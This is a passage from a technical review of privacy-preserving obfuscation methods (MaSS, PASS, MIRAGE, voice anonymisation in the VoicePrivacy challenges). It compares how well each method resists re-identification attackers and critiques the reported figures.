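where H(s) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the record. The network pays a penalty while this estimate is above m. With m set to zero, the penalty disappears once the opponent does no better than someone who knows only how common each value is.

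The estimate is always too low unless the opponent is perfect. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues show that

I(x′; s) − estimated I(x′; s) = average of KL( P(s | x′) ‖ opponent's probabilities )

The right side measures how far the opponent's probabilities are from the correct ones, and it is never negative. Training can therefore bring the estimate to zero by making those probabilities less accurate, while the true mutual information stays high.

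*MaSS* gives the same formula for useful attributes, as a reason to keep retraining the classifier that checks them. An estimate that is too low is fairly harmless for a useful attribute, because the output is more useful than it seems, but for a private attribute it means the output leaks more than it seems to.

The paper on MaSS did include one retrained attacker, in an appendix. On photographs from Adience, retraining raised the accuracy for gender from 52.4%, the level of guessing, to 60.3%, compared with 97.7% on unaltered images. This is a NAG of 17%. MaSS protected gender much less well on CelebA, where the new attacker recovered it with 97.7% accuracy, only about one point less than on unaltered photographs. The two experiments used different photographs and preserved different attributes, and neither paper explains the gap.

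### How PASS chooses a substitute

PASS has no opponent. It processes a record in four steps.

1. Before training, the developer draws a pool of 4,096 records at random from the training data.
2. A neural network converts the user's record x into a list of 512 numbers, f(x). Each pool record x′ has a list of its own, g(x′), which training adjusts directly.
3. The program compares f(x) with every g(x′) and turns the similarities into probabilities.
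4. It draws one pool record according to those probabilities and releases it unchanged.

The formula for the third step is

P(x′ | x) = exp( cos(f(x), g(x′)) / τ ) / Σ exp( cos(f(x), g(x″)) / τ )

where the sum covers the whole pool, and cos is the measure of similarity that CLOAK's encoder also uses. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.01, which makes small differences in similarity matter a great deal. A pool record with a similarity of 0.90 is about seven times as likely to replace the user's record as one with 0.88, and about 150 times as likely as one with 0.85.

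Because the substitute is a real recording, existing apps can use it without retraining. On MotionSense, an activity classifier trained on ordinary data correctly classified 96.5% of PASS's windows but only 14.8% of those from MaSS. Yang and Ardakanian found a similar figure for MaSS, 15.83%, when they compared it with CLOAK.

### The loss function

For one private attribute s and one useful attribute u, the ideal choice of probabilities would minimise

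I(x′; s) − λ · I(x′; u) − μ · I(x′; x)

The first term measures how much information the substitute leaks about the private attribute. The other two, weighted by λ and μ, favour substitutes that reveal the useful attribute and the original record in general. The full version sums these terms over all private and useful attributes.

Mini-batches, the small groups of records that training processes at a time, do not give an unbiased estimate of this quantity. Chen and colleagues therefore derive a loss that they can calculate:

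−H(x′ | s) + λ · log(number of values of u) · average of [ −log P(u′ = u | x) ] + μ · H(x′ | x)

Here u′ is the useful attribute of the substitute, and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the substitutes are spread. The paper's main formula has minus signs before the second and third terms, but the proof has plus signs. With minus signs, training would reward replacing a walking record with a jogging one.

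The private term spreads the substitutes for each gender across the whole pool. The useful term makes a substitute with the same activity more likely. The last term narrows the choice of substitutes for each record. Together they favour an arrangement in which each pool record replaces records of only a few kinds of movement, from both men and women.

The derivation for the private term starts from an identity:

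I(x′; s) = H(x′) − H(x′ | s)

With a pool of K records, H(x′) cannot exceed log K, so the leak is at most

log K − H(x′ | s)

This is an upper limit on the leak, whereas the estimate in MaSS is a lower limit. If the substitutes for men and for women were both spread evenly over the pool, the limit would be zero, and no attacker could learn anything about gender from a single substitute. The argument still holds with mini-batches, because on average they underestimate H(x′ | s) and so raise the limit. For the useful term, the proof uses Fano's inequality to limit how much uncertainty can remain when u′ usually equals u.

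### What the derivation guarantees

The theorem states that the average loss over all mini-batches, plus a constant, is at least as large as the ideal objective. It assumes that every attribute has a finite number of values and that the original record fully determines them. It also requires μ to be no greater than the number of private attributes. (The paper prints the number of useful attributes here, but the proof needs the number of private ones.)

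The theorem is weaker than a guarantee of privacy because it limits only the combination of leak and utility. A good total could in principle combine high utility with a substantial leak. The theorem also does not show that training reaches a low loss, or that the probabilities suit people who differ from those in the training data, and it covers only one released record at a time.

The limit on the private term may be very loose in practice. Suppose that a mini-batch contains 100 windows from women and that each has one likely substitute. The entropy of those substitutes is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, while log 4,096 is 8.3 nats. The calculated limit on the leak would then be at least 3.7 nats, although the actual leak could be zero and cannot exceed 0.69 nats for a two-valued attribute.

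A better check is available because PASS can release only 4,096 different records. Anyone with labelled data and the trained network can average the substitution probabilities over all men and over all women, which gives P(x′ | s) for every record in the pool. The accuracy of the best possible attacker is then

Σ over x′ of [ max over s of P(s) · P(x′ | s) ]

Computing this figure for PASS takes one pass through the data, preferably using test records to avoid overfitting. It cannot be computed for the other obfuscators because their outputs vary continuously. Chen and colleagues report only the accuracy of trained neural networks.

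They also relate PASS to local differential privacy, a formal standard that limits how much an output can depend on one person's data. If no substitute shifts the probabilities of the private attribute by more than a KL divergence of γ, the probability that an ideal attacker gives a particular answer differs by at most √(2γ) between any two original records. With γ = 0.01, that is 14 percentage points. However, the condition must hold for every substitute in the pool, while training reduces only an average, and the paper gives no measured value for γ.

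### Results on motion, speech and faces

The table shows the new attacker's accuracy. The attacker had the same training set as PASS, which was about 47,000 windows for MotionSense, 24,000 recordings for AudioMNIST and 160,000 photographs for CelebA.

| Dataset and private attribute | Guessing | Unaltered data | MaSS | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, gender | 57.0% | 98.0% | 83.7% | 57.0% |
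| MotionSense, identity | 5.3% | 91.7% | 48.4% | 4.6% |
| AudioMNIST, gender | 80.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% | 79.9% |
| CelebA, gender | 59.4% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 61.3% |

With a classifier trained on PASS's output, activity recognition on MotionSense fell only from 97.8% to 96.8%. Digit recognition on AudioMNIST fell from 99.9% to 96.7%. On CelebA, recognition of smiling fell from 92.9% to 92.2%, and recognition of whether the person looks young fell from 87.9% to 85.2%.

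These are strong results, especially because the same attack worked on all six earlier methods. Poor training of the attacker is therefore a much less likely explanation than it was for CLOAK, although a different kind of attacker could still succeed against PASS. PASS still leaked a little on CelebA, where the attacker was two points better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues also trained PASS on only half of the MotionSense training data while giving the attacker all of it. Gender recognition stayed at 57.0%, and activity recognition fell to 95.6%. No independent group appears to have published an attack on PASS that uses labelled examples.

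A much simpler method should do nearly as well as PASS on MotionSense. The phone could infer the activity and release a random stored window of the same activity. Since the activity classifier is right 97.8% of the time on unaltered data, utility should be close to PASS's, and the attacker would learn only what the inferred activity reveals. The paper does not test this baseline on motion data, but Chen and colleagues got a similar result on AudioMNIST when they set μ to zero. Digit recognition was 97.4%, and accuracy at inferring age, accent, gender and identity fell to the level of guessing.

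PASS adds the option of preserving more than the named attributes. At the default weight on AudioMNIST, a classifier could still identify the speaker of the original recording 49.8% of the time. The paper counts this as useful information, but for many users it would be a serious leak.

### Gender and identity in AudioMNIST

In another AudioMNIST experiment, Chen and colleagues hid gender and preserved everything else, including identity. One classifier identified the speaker, out of 60, in 72.7% of recordings. Another recovered gender with 79.4% accuracy, slightly less than always guessing the more common gender would achieve. These results are compatible only under unusual conditions.

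AudioMNIST has 500 recordings from each of 48 men and 12 women. If a substitute revealed nothing about gender, 80% of the recordings that each pool recording replaced would be men's, and the best guess at the speaker would nearly always be a man. The 72.7% of recordings that the classifier recognised would then have to be almost all men's, so it would have recognised about 91% of the men's recordings and hardly any of the women's.

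Several recordings from one speaker would then reveal the speaker's gender. Each man would have more or less his own set of substitutes, and women could account for only a fifth of the uses of each set. Since a woman makes as many recordings as a man, hers would have to be spread over the sets of at least four men. If an attacker had ten recordings from a man, the classifier would assign about nine of them to the same person, whereas ten from a woman would be scattered over several men.

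The other possibility is that single recordings reveal gender and the gender classifier failed to detect it. Either way, an attacker who knows these 60 speakers could probably recover a speaker's gender from a few recordings. Chen and colleagues did not test this. The problem should not arise on MotionSense, where PASS hid identity as well.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPER* that removing gender from face templates, the lists of numbers that recognition systems store instead of photographs, protects only people whom the attacker has not already labelled. If the attacker has a labelled template of someone, they can match a new template of that person to it and learn the person's gender from the label.

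They therefore train their attackers on one collection of faces and test them on others. They report the balanced accuracy of the best of four kinds of attacker. This measure gives men and women equal weight, which avoids the difficulty with AudioMNIST's 80%. Their method held balanced accuracy for gender to at most 52.5%, while face verification still accepted 82.4% of genuine matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. One of the earlier methods in their comparison is also called PASS, but it is unrelated to the PASS discussed in this section. The same protocol would be a useful test of record substitution.

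### When the useful attribute reveals the private one

Like CLOAK, PASS cannot hide a private attribute that the useful one reveals. Chen and colleagues put a number on this conflict by extending a result from MaSS. For one useful attribute, it is

I(x′; u) ≤ I(x′; s) + H(u | s)

H(u | s) is the uncertainty about the useful attribute that remains for someone who already knows the private one. If it is zero, an output that reveals information about the useful attribute must leak at least as much about the private one. Developers can calculate H(u | s) from labelled data before training to check whether preserving the useful attribute is compatible with hiding the private one.

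The limit explains why PASS could preserve so much information about identity in AudioMNIST. The identity of one of 60 equally common speakers carries 4.09 nats of information, and 3.59 of these remain once the speaker's gender is known. Hiding gender in each recording therefore requires losing only 0.50 nats.

In CelebA, hiding smiling conflicted much more with preserving other facial features. Chen and colleagues tried to hide gender and smiling while preserving four attributes, including an open mouth and high cheekbones. The attacker recognised smiling with 70.0% accuracy, compared with 50.8% by guessing. They then moved more attributes to the private list until only high cheekbones remained to be preserved. The attacker's accuracy on smiling rose to 83.3%, although having fewer attributes to preserve might be expected to make a smile easier to hide.

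The weights are a likely reason. The default settings seem to balance the total weight of the useful attributes against that of the private ones, so the last useful attribute would have received all the weight assigned to useful attributes. Recognition of high cheekbones rose from 71.6% to 85.4% over the same experiments, and raised cheeks are part of a smile.

Chen and colleagues describe the results as consistently high for all combinations of attributes. Their summary score is the average NAG of the useful attributes minus that of the private ones, and in the last experiment it is 64.4%. But the NAG for smiling, a private attribute, was 77.2%. The private average was still low because three of the other four private attributes scored below 17%. A user who wanted to hide whether they were smiling would have had little protection.

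### Whose records go into the pool

PASS protects users by releasing other people's data. In the experiments, the substitute records come from the training set. *Systems and Methods for Utility-Preserving Private Attribute Suppression* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a patent application by JPMorgan Chase, describes the same arrangement. Each released record is a window of a real person's movement data or an image of a real person's face. Because apps receive these records unaltered, the people they come from would need to consent. Synthetic records could avoid this need, but the PASS paper does not test them.

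The size and make-up of the pool matter surprisingly little. On AudioMNIST, Chen and colleagues varied the pool's size from 1,024 to 24,000 recordings and the proportion of men from 10% to 90%. The attacker's accuracy at inferring gender stayed at about 80%. Even when half the pool were recordings of the digit zero, digit recognition fell only to 94.4%.

The developer must choose the private attributes before training and retrain PASS whenever that list changes. PASS also needs labels for the useful attributes to preserve them reliably. In the main CelebA experiment, recognition of an open mouth, which PASS was not set to preserve, fell from 94.0% to 79.9%.

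This method cannot preserve some uses of motion data. A substitute window can show the right activity, but its steps are someone else's, and the next window may come from yet another person. An app could still log that the user went jogging, but it could not reliably count the user's steps or follow changes in their gait.

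## Skeleton recordings of movement: MIRAGE

Clinics and virtual-reality platforms often work with skeleton recordings, which give the three-dimensional position of each joint in every frame. The Kinect v2, a depth camera common in this research, records 30 frames a second. Each frame consists of 75 numbers, three for each of 25 joints. The recordings contain no face, clothing or voice. A clinic that assesses how a patient walks needs that patient's own movements, so it cannot use someone else's recording instead.

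A skeleton recording can still identify a person. The distances between joints reveal height and limb length, which barely change between recordings, and the sequence of positions shows gait, posture and timing. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, trained three types of network on recordings of 40 people, and the networks identified the right person in 77% to 82% of clips. On a second dataset, similar networks recognised gender with 86% to 88% accuracy in people whose data was not used in training. The attacks on motion-sensor data were not tested on new people in this way.

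Movement identifies people even without a body outline. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) took recordings of 57 people walking and kept only the change in each point's position between frames. A classifier trained on ordinary recordings did no better than chance at identifying people from this reduced data, but one trained on the reduced data could still tell them apart. Body proportions may have helped a little, since longer legs move further in each frame.

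### Correcting each frame

Moon and colleagues built an obfuscator that moves the joints slightly. A small network receives one frame at a time and outputs a correction, which the program adds to the original positions. Training reduces

action error − a · H + b · squared distance from the original

where a and b are weights. H is the entropy of an identity classifier's answer, which is highest when the classifier considers everyone equally likely. Moon and colleagues chose entropy to avoid rewarding wrong answers that an attacker could reverse. As in Olympus, the action classifier stays fixed during training.

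In MIRAGE's own test, identification fell from 81% to 4.2%, while action recognition fell only from 95.1% to 91.8%. The test measured identification with a second classifier trained on unaltered recordings, so the result applies to an attacker who does not retrain on anonymised recordings.

Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, extend this design. Despite the word "generative" in its full title, MIRAGE does not build a new movement from scratch. It releases

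s_t + β · δ_t, where δ_t = G(s₁, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the current frame, δ_t is the correction, and β, normally 1, sets the correction's strength. G is a Transformer that can use every frame so far, so the correction can depend on how a person moves as well as on the current pose. G never needs future frames, so a device can release each frame as it arrives. On average, MIRAGE moves a joint by 21 cm, with the largest shifts in the legs and the smallest in the spine.

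G trains with two identity classifiers and two action classifiers. One of each takes G's internal description of the movement as input, and the other takes the finished output. G learns to make the identity classifiers fail and the action classifiers succeed. Another network learns to group recordings of the same person, while G learns to scatter them. A further network learns to distinguish altered recordings from real ones, and penalties discourage large changes to positions, speeds and bone lengths.

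MIRAGE makes no random choices after training, so an attacker with a copy can produce exactly the corrections that a victim's device would make.

### Moving the action to another body

The other methods in the comparison use motion retargeting, a technique from animation that transfers one performer's movement to another's body. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (Carr, Xu and Lu, 2024) adapted it to privacy. In the basic version, DMR, one encoder extracts the movement from the user's recording and another extracts the body proportions from a recording of someone else. A decoder combines the two, so the output should show the user's action with the other person's proportions.

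The movement code can still contain evidence of the user's gait. PMR, the privacy version, therefore trains the movement encoder against an identity classifier and the body encoder against an action classifier. Each encoder also has a classifier that rewards it for keeping the information it should carry. A later method, DisentangledTMR, does the same job with Transformers. All three methods need a second person's skeleton, and DisentangledTMR also has to wait for the end of the clip.

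### Attackers with and without the obfuscator

Carr and colleagues tested all these methods on NTU RGB+D 60, the dataset of 40 people that Moon and colleagues had used for identity. Identity is the private attribute and the action is the public one. Chance accuracy is 2.5% for identity and about 2% for the 49 single-person actions.

Both attackers in the paper have unaltered recordings of all 40 people, labelled with their identities. The attacker that the paper calls passive is a fixed attacker. The one it calls adaptive is a labelled attacker, and it also has the obfuscator or can send recordings through it.

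The table gives results for SGN, a network designed to recognise actions that Carr and colleagues also trained to recognise people. "Existing" means trained on unaltered data, and "retrained" means trained on the obfuscator's output.

| Method | Action, existing | Action, retrained | Identity, fixed attacker | Identity, labelled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 89.1% | 89.1% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
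| Moon et al. | 88.7% | 88.7% | 44.3% | 69.4% |
| MIRAGE | 37.0% | 83.9% | 10.4% | 43.4% |
| DMR | 5.0% | 43.1% | 14.2% | 38.1% |
| PMR | 2.4% | 19.9% | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| DisentangledTMR | 75.8% | 55.4% | 22.1% | 12.2% |

Moon and colleagues' method lowered the identification accuracy of an attacker with labelled examples by only six points. MIRAGE lowered it by 32 points, but the attacker still identified people about 17 times as often as expected by chance.

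Carr and colleagues ran five more labelled attacks on the output of one trained copy of MIRAGE. With longer training and settings tuned for identification, SGN identified the right person in 42.0% of clips. MixFormer, another action-recognition network, reached 48.1% with ordinary training and 49.3% with the longer, tuned version, the highest of all six attacks. Two networks designed to recognise gait, GaitGraph2 and GaitMixer, reached 42.4% and 25.7% respectively. Carr and colleagues say that MIRAGE "does not anonymize".

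Giving the training opponents more influence weakened the attack but did not stop it. Raising the weight on the identity terms from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the labelled attacker's accuracy from 47.2% to 40.1%. Doubling the weight to 2.0 gave 41.1%.

### Letting the legitimate user retrain

MIRAGE's utility depends heavily on whether the app's developer may retrain the action classifier. An existing classifier correctly labels 37.0% of anonymised clips, but one retrained on MIRAGE's output correctly labels 83.9%. Most of the information about the action remains, but in a form that the existing classifier was not trained on. The same is true of identity, so retraining also helps the attacker.

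A test that lets only one side retrain can make the same method look excellent or almost useless, depending on which side it is. MIRAGE appears to have 83.9% utility and 10.4% identification if only the developer retrains, but 37.0% utility and 43.4% identification if only the attacker does. The early evaluation of the Anonymizing Autoencoder let only the developer retrain.

A fair comparison lets both the attacker and the developer of the action classifier retrain their models, because both need labelled recordings and a way to obfuscate them. They are often the same company. A developer who can train an action classifier on MIRAGE's output can also train an identity classifier on it, given a list of who made which recording.

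The more flattering figures could apply if the organisation that collects the data kept the obfuscator on its own servers, trained the action classifier itself and gave the developer only the finished classifier. The developer would then need a leak of labelled output to run the stronger attack.

Developers who cannot retrain their action classifier could reduce the strength of MIRAGE's correction. At β = 0.3, an existing classifier recognises 77.7% of actions, but the accuracy of an attacker with labelled examples rises to 59.6%.

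### Methods that leak less

An attacker with labelled examples identifies fewer people after DMR or PMR than after MIRAGE, but DMR and PMR spoil the recordings for most purposes. Even a retrained classifier recognises only 43.1% of actions after DMR and 19.9% after PMR.

Earlier figures for PMR were much more favourable. *Privacy-centric Deep Motion Retargeting for Anonymization of Skeleton-Based Motion Visualization (Supplementary Materials)* (2025), from the same research group, gives re-identification rates below 8–10% for PMR and about 25% for DMR. The labelled attacker's 24.2% and 38.1% are well above both. The same document lists scores for recognising staggering, chest pain and headache after PMR that match those for unaltered data to three decimal places. These matches are hard to reconcile with the later tests, in which an existing classifier scored 2.4% across all actions, and a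 copying error seems possible.

DisentangledTMR's results need a different correction because retraining lowered the attacker's accuracy from 22.1% to 12.2% and the developer's from 75.8% to 55.4%. More information should not make either of them worse off, because both could keep the old classifier. The paper does not explain the drop. One possible reason is that DisentangledTMR's output for the training recordings differed from its output for the test recordings, for instance because of the skeletons it borrowed.

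Whatever the cause, 12.2% underestimates the leak, which averages at least 22.1%. Even the most private of the five trained copies let the fixed attacker identify 16.7% of clips. By the same reasoning, utility is at least 75.8%, so DisentangledTMR destroys much less than the retrained figure suggests. Compared with MIRAGE, it loses about eight points of action recognition and roughly halves the highest measured identification rate. A successfully trained labelled attacker might considerably narrow the gap in identification rates.

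### How much of the improvement comes from memory

Carr and colleagues present the use of past frames as MIRAGE's main addition to the earlier design. They acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of this feature, because MIRAGE also makes larger changes to the recordings and has a different training objective. Moon's obfuscator moves joints by 9 cm on average, less than half as far as MIRAGE does.

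Their results suggest that the size of the change matters most. With β reduced to 0.1, MIRAGE gives 88.9% action recognition after retraining and 69.9% identification, almost exactly the figures for Moon's method. When MIRAGE was limited to the last 25 frames, less than a second of movement, the labelled attacker reached 48.6%, compared with 41.9% for the same training run with unlimited memory. Memory seems to help, but even the short version is far below the 69.4% for Moon's method. These are single runs. A more direct test would let Moon's obfuscator make larger changes and check whether it reaches MIRAGE's level.

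The baseline, Moon's obfuscation, may also be weaker here than in the original paper. In the MIRAGE experiments, a fixed attacker identified people in 44.3% of clips after this obfuscation, about ten times the 4.2% originally reported. Carr and colleagues used the original network and objective, but they replaced the classifiers that guide training with SGN and adjusted one of the weights. They do not discuss the discrepancy. The 4.2% claim still does not cover an attacker with labelled examples, but the discrepancy makes the exact difference between the two methods uncertain.

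Another option is to alter the recordings randomly. *Pantomime* (Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, 2026) encodes each pose or transition with a model trained on general human movement, adds random noise to the code and decodes it. It also removes the person's body shape. The accuracy of an attacker trained on the altered recordings falls to 10% on datasets of 50 to 57 people.

That figure is partly a choice, since Hanisch and colleagues increased the noise until their classifier reached a target of 10% or 20%. The quality of the movement at that setting is therefore more informative. They report that it still looks natural, but Carr and colleagues did not include Pantomime in their comparison, so the 10% and MIRAGE's 43.4% are weak evidence of which method is better.

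### What 43% means for one person

The attacker's first guess, out of 40 names, was right for 43.4% of the clips. This does not mean that only 43% of the people are identifiable, because a clip lasts at most ten seconds and an attacker will usually have more than one per person.

An attacker with ten clips of one person could guess a name for each clip and choose the name that comes up most often. This gives the right answer whenever the correct name comes up more often than any other, even if it comes up in fewer than half the clips. If each guess had a 43.4% chance of being correct, and the errors were independent and evenly spread over the other 39 people, the final answer would be right about 94% of the time.

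As with motion-sensor data, the gain would be smaller if most errors involved the same people. At the extreme, an attacker could reach a rate of 43% by always recognising 17 of the 40 people and never recognising the other 23.

The results for the fixed attacker differ widely between people. For one trained copy of MIRAGE, SGN identified 8.7% of all clips, but 0.7% of the median person's clips and 41.2% of the most exposed person's. The same two people were the most exposed for seven of the twelve classifiers tested. Carr and colleagues do not break down the labelled attacker's results by person, so a participant cannot tell from the average how well MIRAGE would protect them.

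The number of candidates also affects the identification rate. The labelled attacker identified 36.5% of clips with 106 people in a larger version of the dataset, and 17.8% with 100 people in another collection, ETRI-Activity3D. But an attacker may be able to shorten the list of candidates, for example to four if a recording comes from a headset that only four members of a household use. In their 2023 experiments, Hanisch and colleagues found that reducing the number of people usually raised the identification rate by more than the change in chance level could explain.

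### The same people and the same performances

The labelled people and the targets are the same 40 people. This is unavoidable when identity is the private attribute, because a classifier cannot identify someone without a labelled example of them. The result therefore applies only when the attacker already has a labelled recording of the victim.

For *NTU RGB+D*, Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues (2016) filmed each performance with three cameras at once. Carr and colleagues follow the standard split, which uses one camera for testing and the other two for training. For nearly every clip under attack, the attacker therefore also has labelled recordings of the same performance from two other angles.

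The classifier trains on other views of the movements in the test, so it could recognise a particular wave of the hand instead of the person's usual way of waving. An attacker whose labelled recordings came from another day might do worse than 43.4%. The action classifiers have the same overlap, which probably inflates their scores too. Training on one session and testing on another would show how much of MIRAGE's leak comes from lasting features of a person.

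## Anonymised speech: the VoicePrivacy challenges

Voice anonymisation changes who seems to be speaking in a recording but keeps the words. A call centre might use it before sending customers' calls to an outside company for analysis. The speaker's identity is the private attribute and the words are the public one. Sometimes the anonymised recording must also keep the speaker's emotion, for instance because the company wants to know which callers were angry.

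In the VoicePrivacy challenges, held in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, teams submit speech anonymisation systems, and the organisers test them all on the same recordings. The 2024 edition, which added the requirement to preserve emotion, drew 36 systems from 13 teams (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*). Since 2022, the official attacker has trained on anonymised speech from known speakers, so the privacy results since then are for an attacker with labelled examples. The test of CLOAK on spoken digits, by contrast, used only fixed attackers.

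### Replacing the voice

One standard system, which the organisers supply as baseline B1, works in five steps.

1. A speech-recognition network extracts features that describe the sounds of the words.
2. The program measures how the pitch changes over time.
3. A speaker-recognition network summarises the voice as an x-vector, a list of 512 numbers.
4. The program compares this x-vector with those of a pool of other people, takes the 200 that differ most from it, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
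5. A synthesiser turns the averaged x-vector, the sound features and the pitch into new speech.

The result sounds like a pseudo-speaker, who need not be a real person. Only the fourth step hides the real speaker. The sound features and the pitch stay unchanged, and both can contain traces of accent, rhythm and intonation.

Other systems discard more of the original speech. The 2024 entry T8-1 transcribes the recording and synthesises new speech from the text, keeping only the words.

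### Three attackers

The attacker starts with named recordings of the people of interest, called enrolment recordings, and compares them with an anonymised recording. The comparison uses a speaker-recognition model, which converts each recording into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) distinguishes three attackers by what they do with the anonymisation system.

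| Attacker | Enrolment recordings | Training data for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised | Unaltered |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised | Anonymised |

The ignorant attacker is a fixed attacker. The lazy-informed attacker anonymises the enrolment recordings with the victim's system, so that both sets of recordings being compared have been processed similarly, but does not retrain the model.

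The semi-informed attacker also takes a large public collection of speech with known speakers, anonymises it with the same system and trains a new model to recognise the original speakers. This attacker is called semi-informed because they don't know the random choices the system made for the victim's recording. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) also tested a fully informed attacker, who knows which target voice the system chose.

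The same paper left out results for attackers who anonymise only the enrolment recordings, because these attackers did much worse than those who retrained, and anyone can retrain with public data. The organisers' launch paper, *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020), acknowledges that retraining strengthens the attack, but postpones testing this to a later phase with volunteers' data. According to *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), the most important change between the 2020 and 2022 editions was the move from the lazy-informed to the semi-informed attacker.

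### Equal error rate

The attacker has to choose a threshold above which a similarity score counts as a match. A high threshold misses many genuine matches, and a low one accepts many false ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the two kinds of mistake are equally common:

EER = P_miss(θ) = P_false match(θ)

Suppose an attacker compares 100 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 1,000 pairs from different speakers. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, the attacker misses 45 same-speaker pairs (45%) and wrongly accepts 80 different-speaker pairs (8%). Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduces the misses to 20 and raises the false acceptances to 200. Both error rates are then 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%.

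The ideal equal error rate (EER) for the defender is 50%. If the scores contain no information about the speaker, any threshold accepts the same share of genuine and false pairs. A threshold that accepts 30% of each misses 70% of the genuine pairs and wrongly accepts 30% of the false ones. The two error rates are equal only when the threshold accepts half of each. An EER of 60% would be worse for the defender than 50%, because the attacker could reverse the scores and get 40%.

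The EER is an average over all pairs, measured at a single threshold. In the example, the attacker accepts 80 genuine matches and 200 false ones, so most of the accepted matches are wrong despite an EER of 20%. An attacker who wants to be sure of a few victims would set a much higher threshold. *VoxGuard* (2025) argues for measuring attacks at such thresholds, where false matches are rare, and concludes that the EER substantially underestimates the leak.

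The average can also hide differences between groups. In the 2024 results, system T17 had an average EER of 27.20%, with 34.13% for women and 20.26% for men.

### What retraining recovers

In the 2024 tests, the x-vector pipeline (B1) gave almost no protection against a retrained model. The semi-informed attacker's EER was 6.08%, compared with 4.59% for unaltered speech. Replacing the x-vector makes a recording sound like someone else, but a retrained model can evidently recognise the speaker from what remains.

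T8-1, the text-based system, reached 49.53%, close to the ideal. It also kept the words fairly well. A speech recogniser got 3.75% of them wrong, compared with 1.85% for the original recordings. But recognition of four emotions fell from 71.10% to 30.59%, when guessing would give 25%. This is unsurprising, since a transcript doesn't record tone of voice.

These utility figures come from recognisers trained on unaltered speech. Only the attacker retrains on anonymised data, as in the skeleton experiments, and this is the least favourable setup for the defender. In 2022, the speech recogniser was also trained on anonymised data.

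### The Attacker Challenge

A semi-informed attacker is only one model, and a better one might identify speakers more accurately. The organisers therefore held a competition for attackers, described in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025). It covered seven anonymisation systems from 2024: the baselines B3, B4 and B5, and four entries that had scored above 40%.

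According to *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), attackers received the anonymised target recordings, the enrolment recordings and training data in both original and anonymised form, and a description of each anonymisation system, with its software when available. The training data contained 104,014 recordings from 921 speakers.

The baseline attacker, taken from the 2024 challenge, was a standard speaker-recognition network (ECAPA-TDNN) trained on the anonymised recordings. It averaged the number lists for a person's enrolment recordings and compared the average with the target recording's list. Its EERs against the seven systems ranged from 27.32% to 42.75%.

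Eleven teams submitted 55 attacks. The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value. For six of the seven systems, the winning team started from a model that could already recognise speakers in ordinary speech and fine-tuned it on the anonymised recordings. For the seventh system, T8-5, the winning team combined a network trained on mixed datasets with a scoring method trained on anonymised speech.

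Another team fine-tuned a single model on the output of all the systems. *VoxATtack* (2025) describes this as ineffective and suggests that an attacker needs to account for the specific anonymisation system. An attacker who doesn't know which system the victim used would therefore probably do worse than the winners.

The organisers conclude that earlier tests had overestimated the protection, but that the best systems still offer a moderate amount, with EERs above 25%. Their later paper on the 2024 edition gives inconsistent EERs for the four strongest entries after the new attacks, with 20% or more in one place and below 20% in another. The lower figure does not fit this competition, because all four started above 40%, and cutting that by 44% would leave at least 22%.

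### A high score from a weak attacker

T8-5 shows how a test can overestimate protection. It anonymises each recording with either T8-1's text-based method or a voice-conversion method, chosen at random. The conversion method replaces each short slice of speech with similar slices from another person. On its own, the text-based method has an EER of 49.53%, while the conversion method has an EER of only 6.94%. The mixture had an EER of 41.28% against the baseline attacker.

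Tomashenko and colleagues say that T8-5 uses voice conversion for 40% of recordings, but the emotion recognition scores suggest that the shares are reversed, with 60% converted. In either case, an attacker should be able to do much better than 41.28%.

The two methods probably leave different traces, so suppose the attacker can tell which one produced a recording. The attacker could use a model trained on converted speech for those recordings and guess for the rest. The average error rate would be

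0.6 × 6.94% + 0.4 × 49.53% = 24%

or 32% if the published shares are correct. The average would also conceal that the converted recordings had hardly any protection, whatever happened to the others.

Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* that a poorly trained speaker-recognition model can make an anonymisation system look better than it is. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) likewise treats the EER as reflecting both the defender's success at removing traces of the speaker and the attacker's failure to detect those that remain.

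### Timing, words and a stronger official attacker

Later attacks have tried to identify speakers by features other than the sound of the voice. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) build attacks that use how long a speaker takes over each speech sound in its context. Timing is a promising target because some anonymisation systems preserve it exactly. B3, for example, gives its synthesiser a new artificial voice and randomly changes the pitch and loudness, but keeps the original duration of every sound.

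A speaker's words can also identify them. VoxATtack uses the sound and the text of a recording, and one entry in the Attacker Challenge trained on text alone, though it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. The test recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, so two recordings of the same reader may share an author's style or a character's name. An anonymisation system that preserves the words cannot remove this evidence, though the evidence may be much weaker in ordinary conversation.

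The organisers adopted a stronger attacker for the 2026 edition, described in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, March 2026). The attacker takes WavLM, a large speech model trained on 94,000 hours of recordings, trains it further on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices, and then fine-tunes it on the output of the system under attack. The table compares the EERs of the 2024 and 2026 attackers on the same systems.

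| System | 2024 attacker | 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 4.59% | 3.91% |
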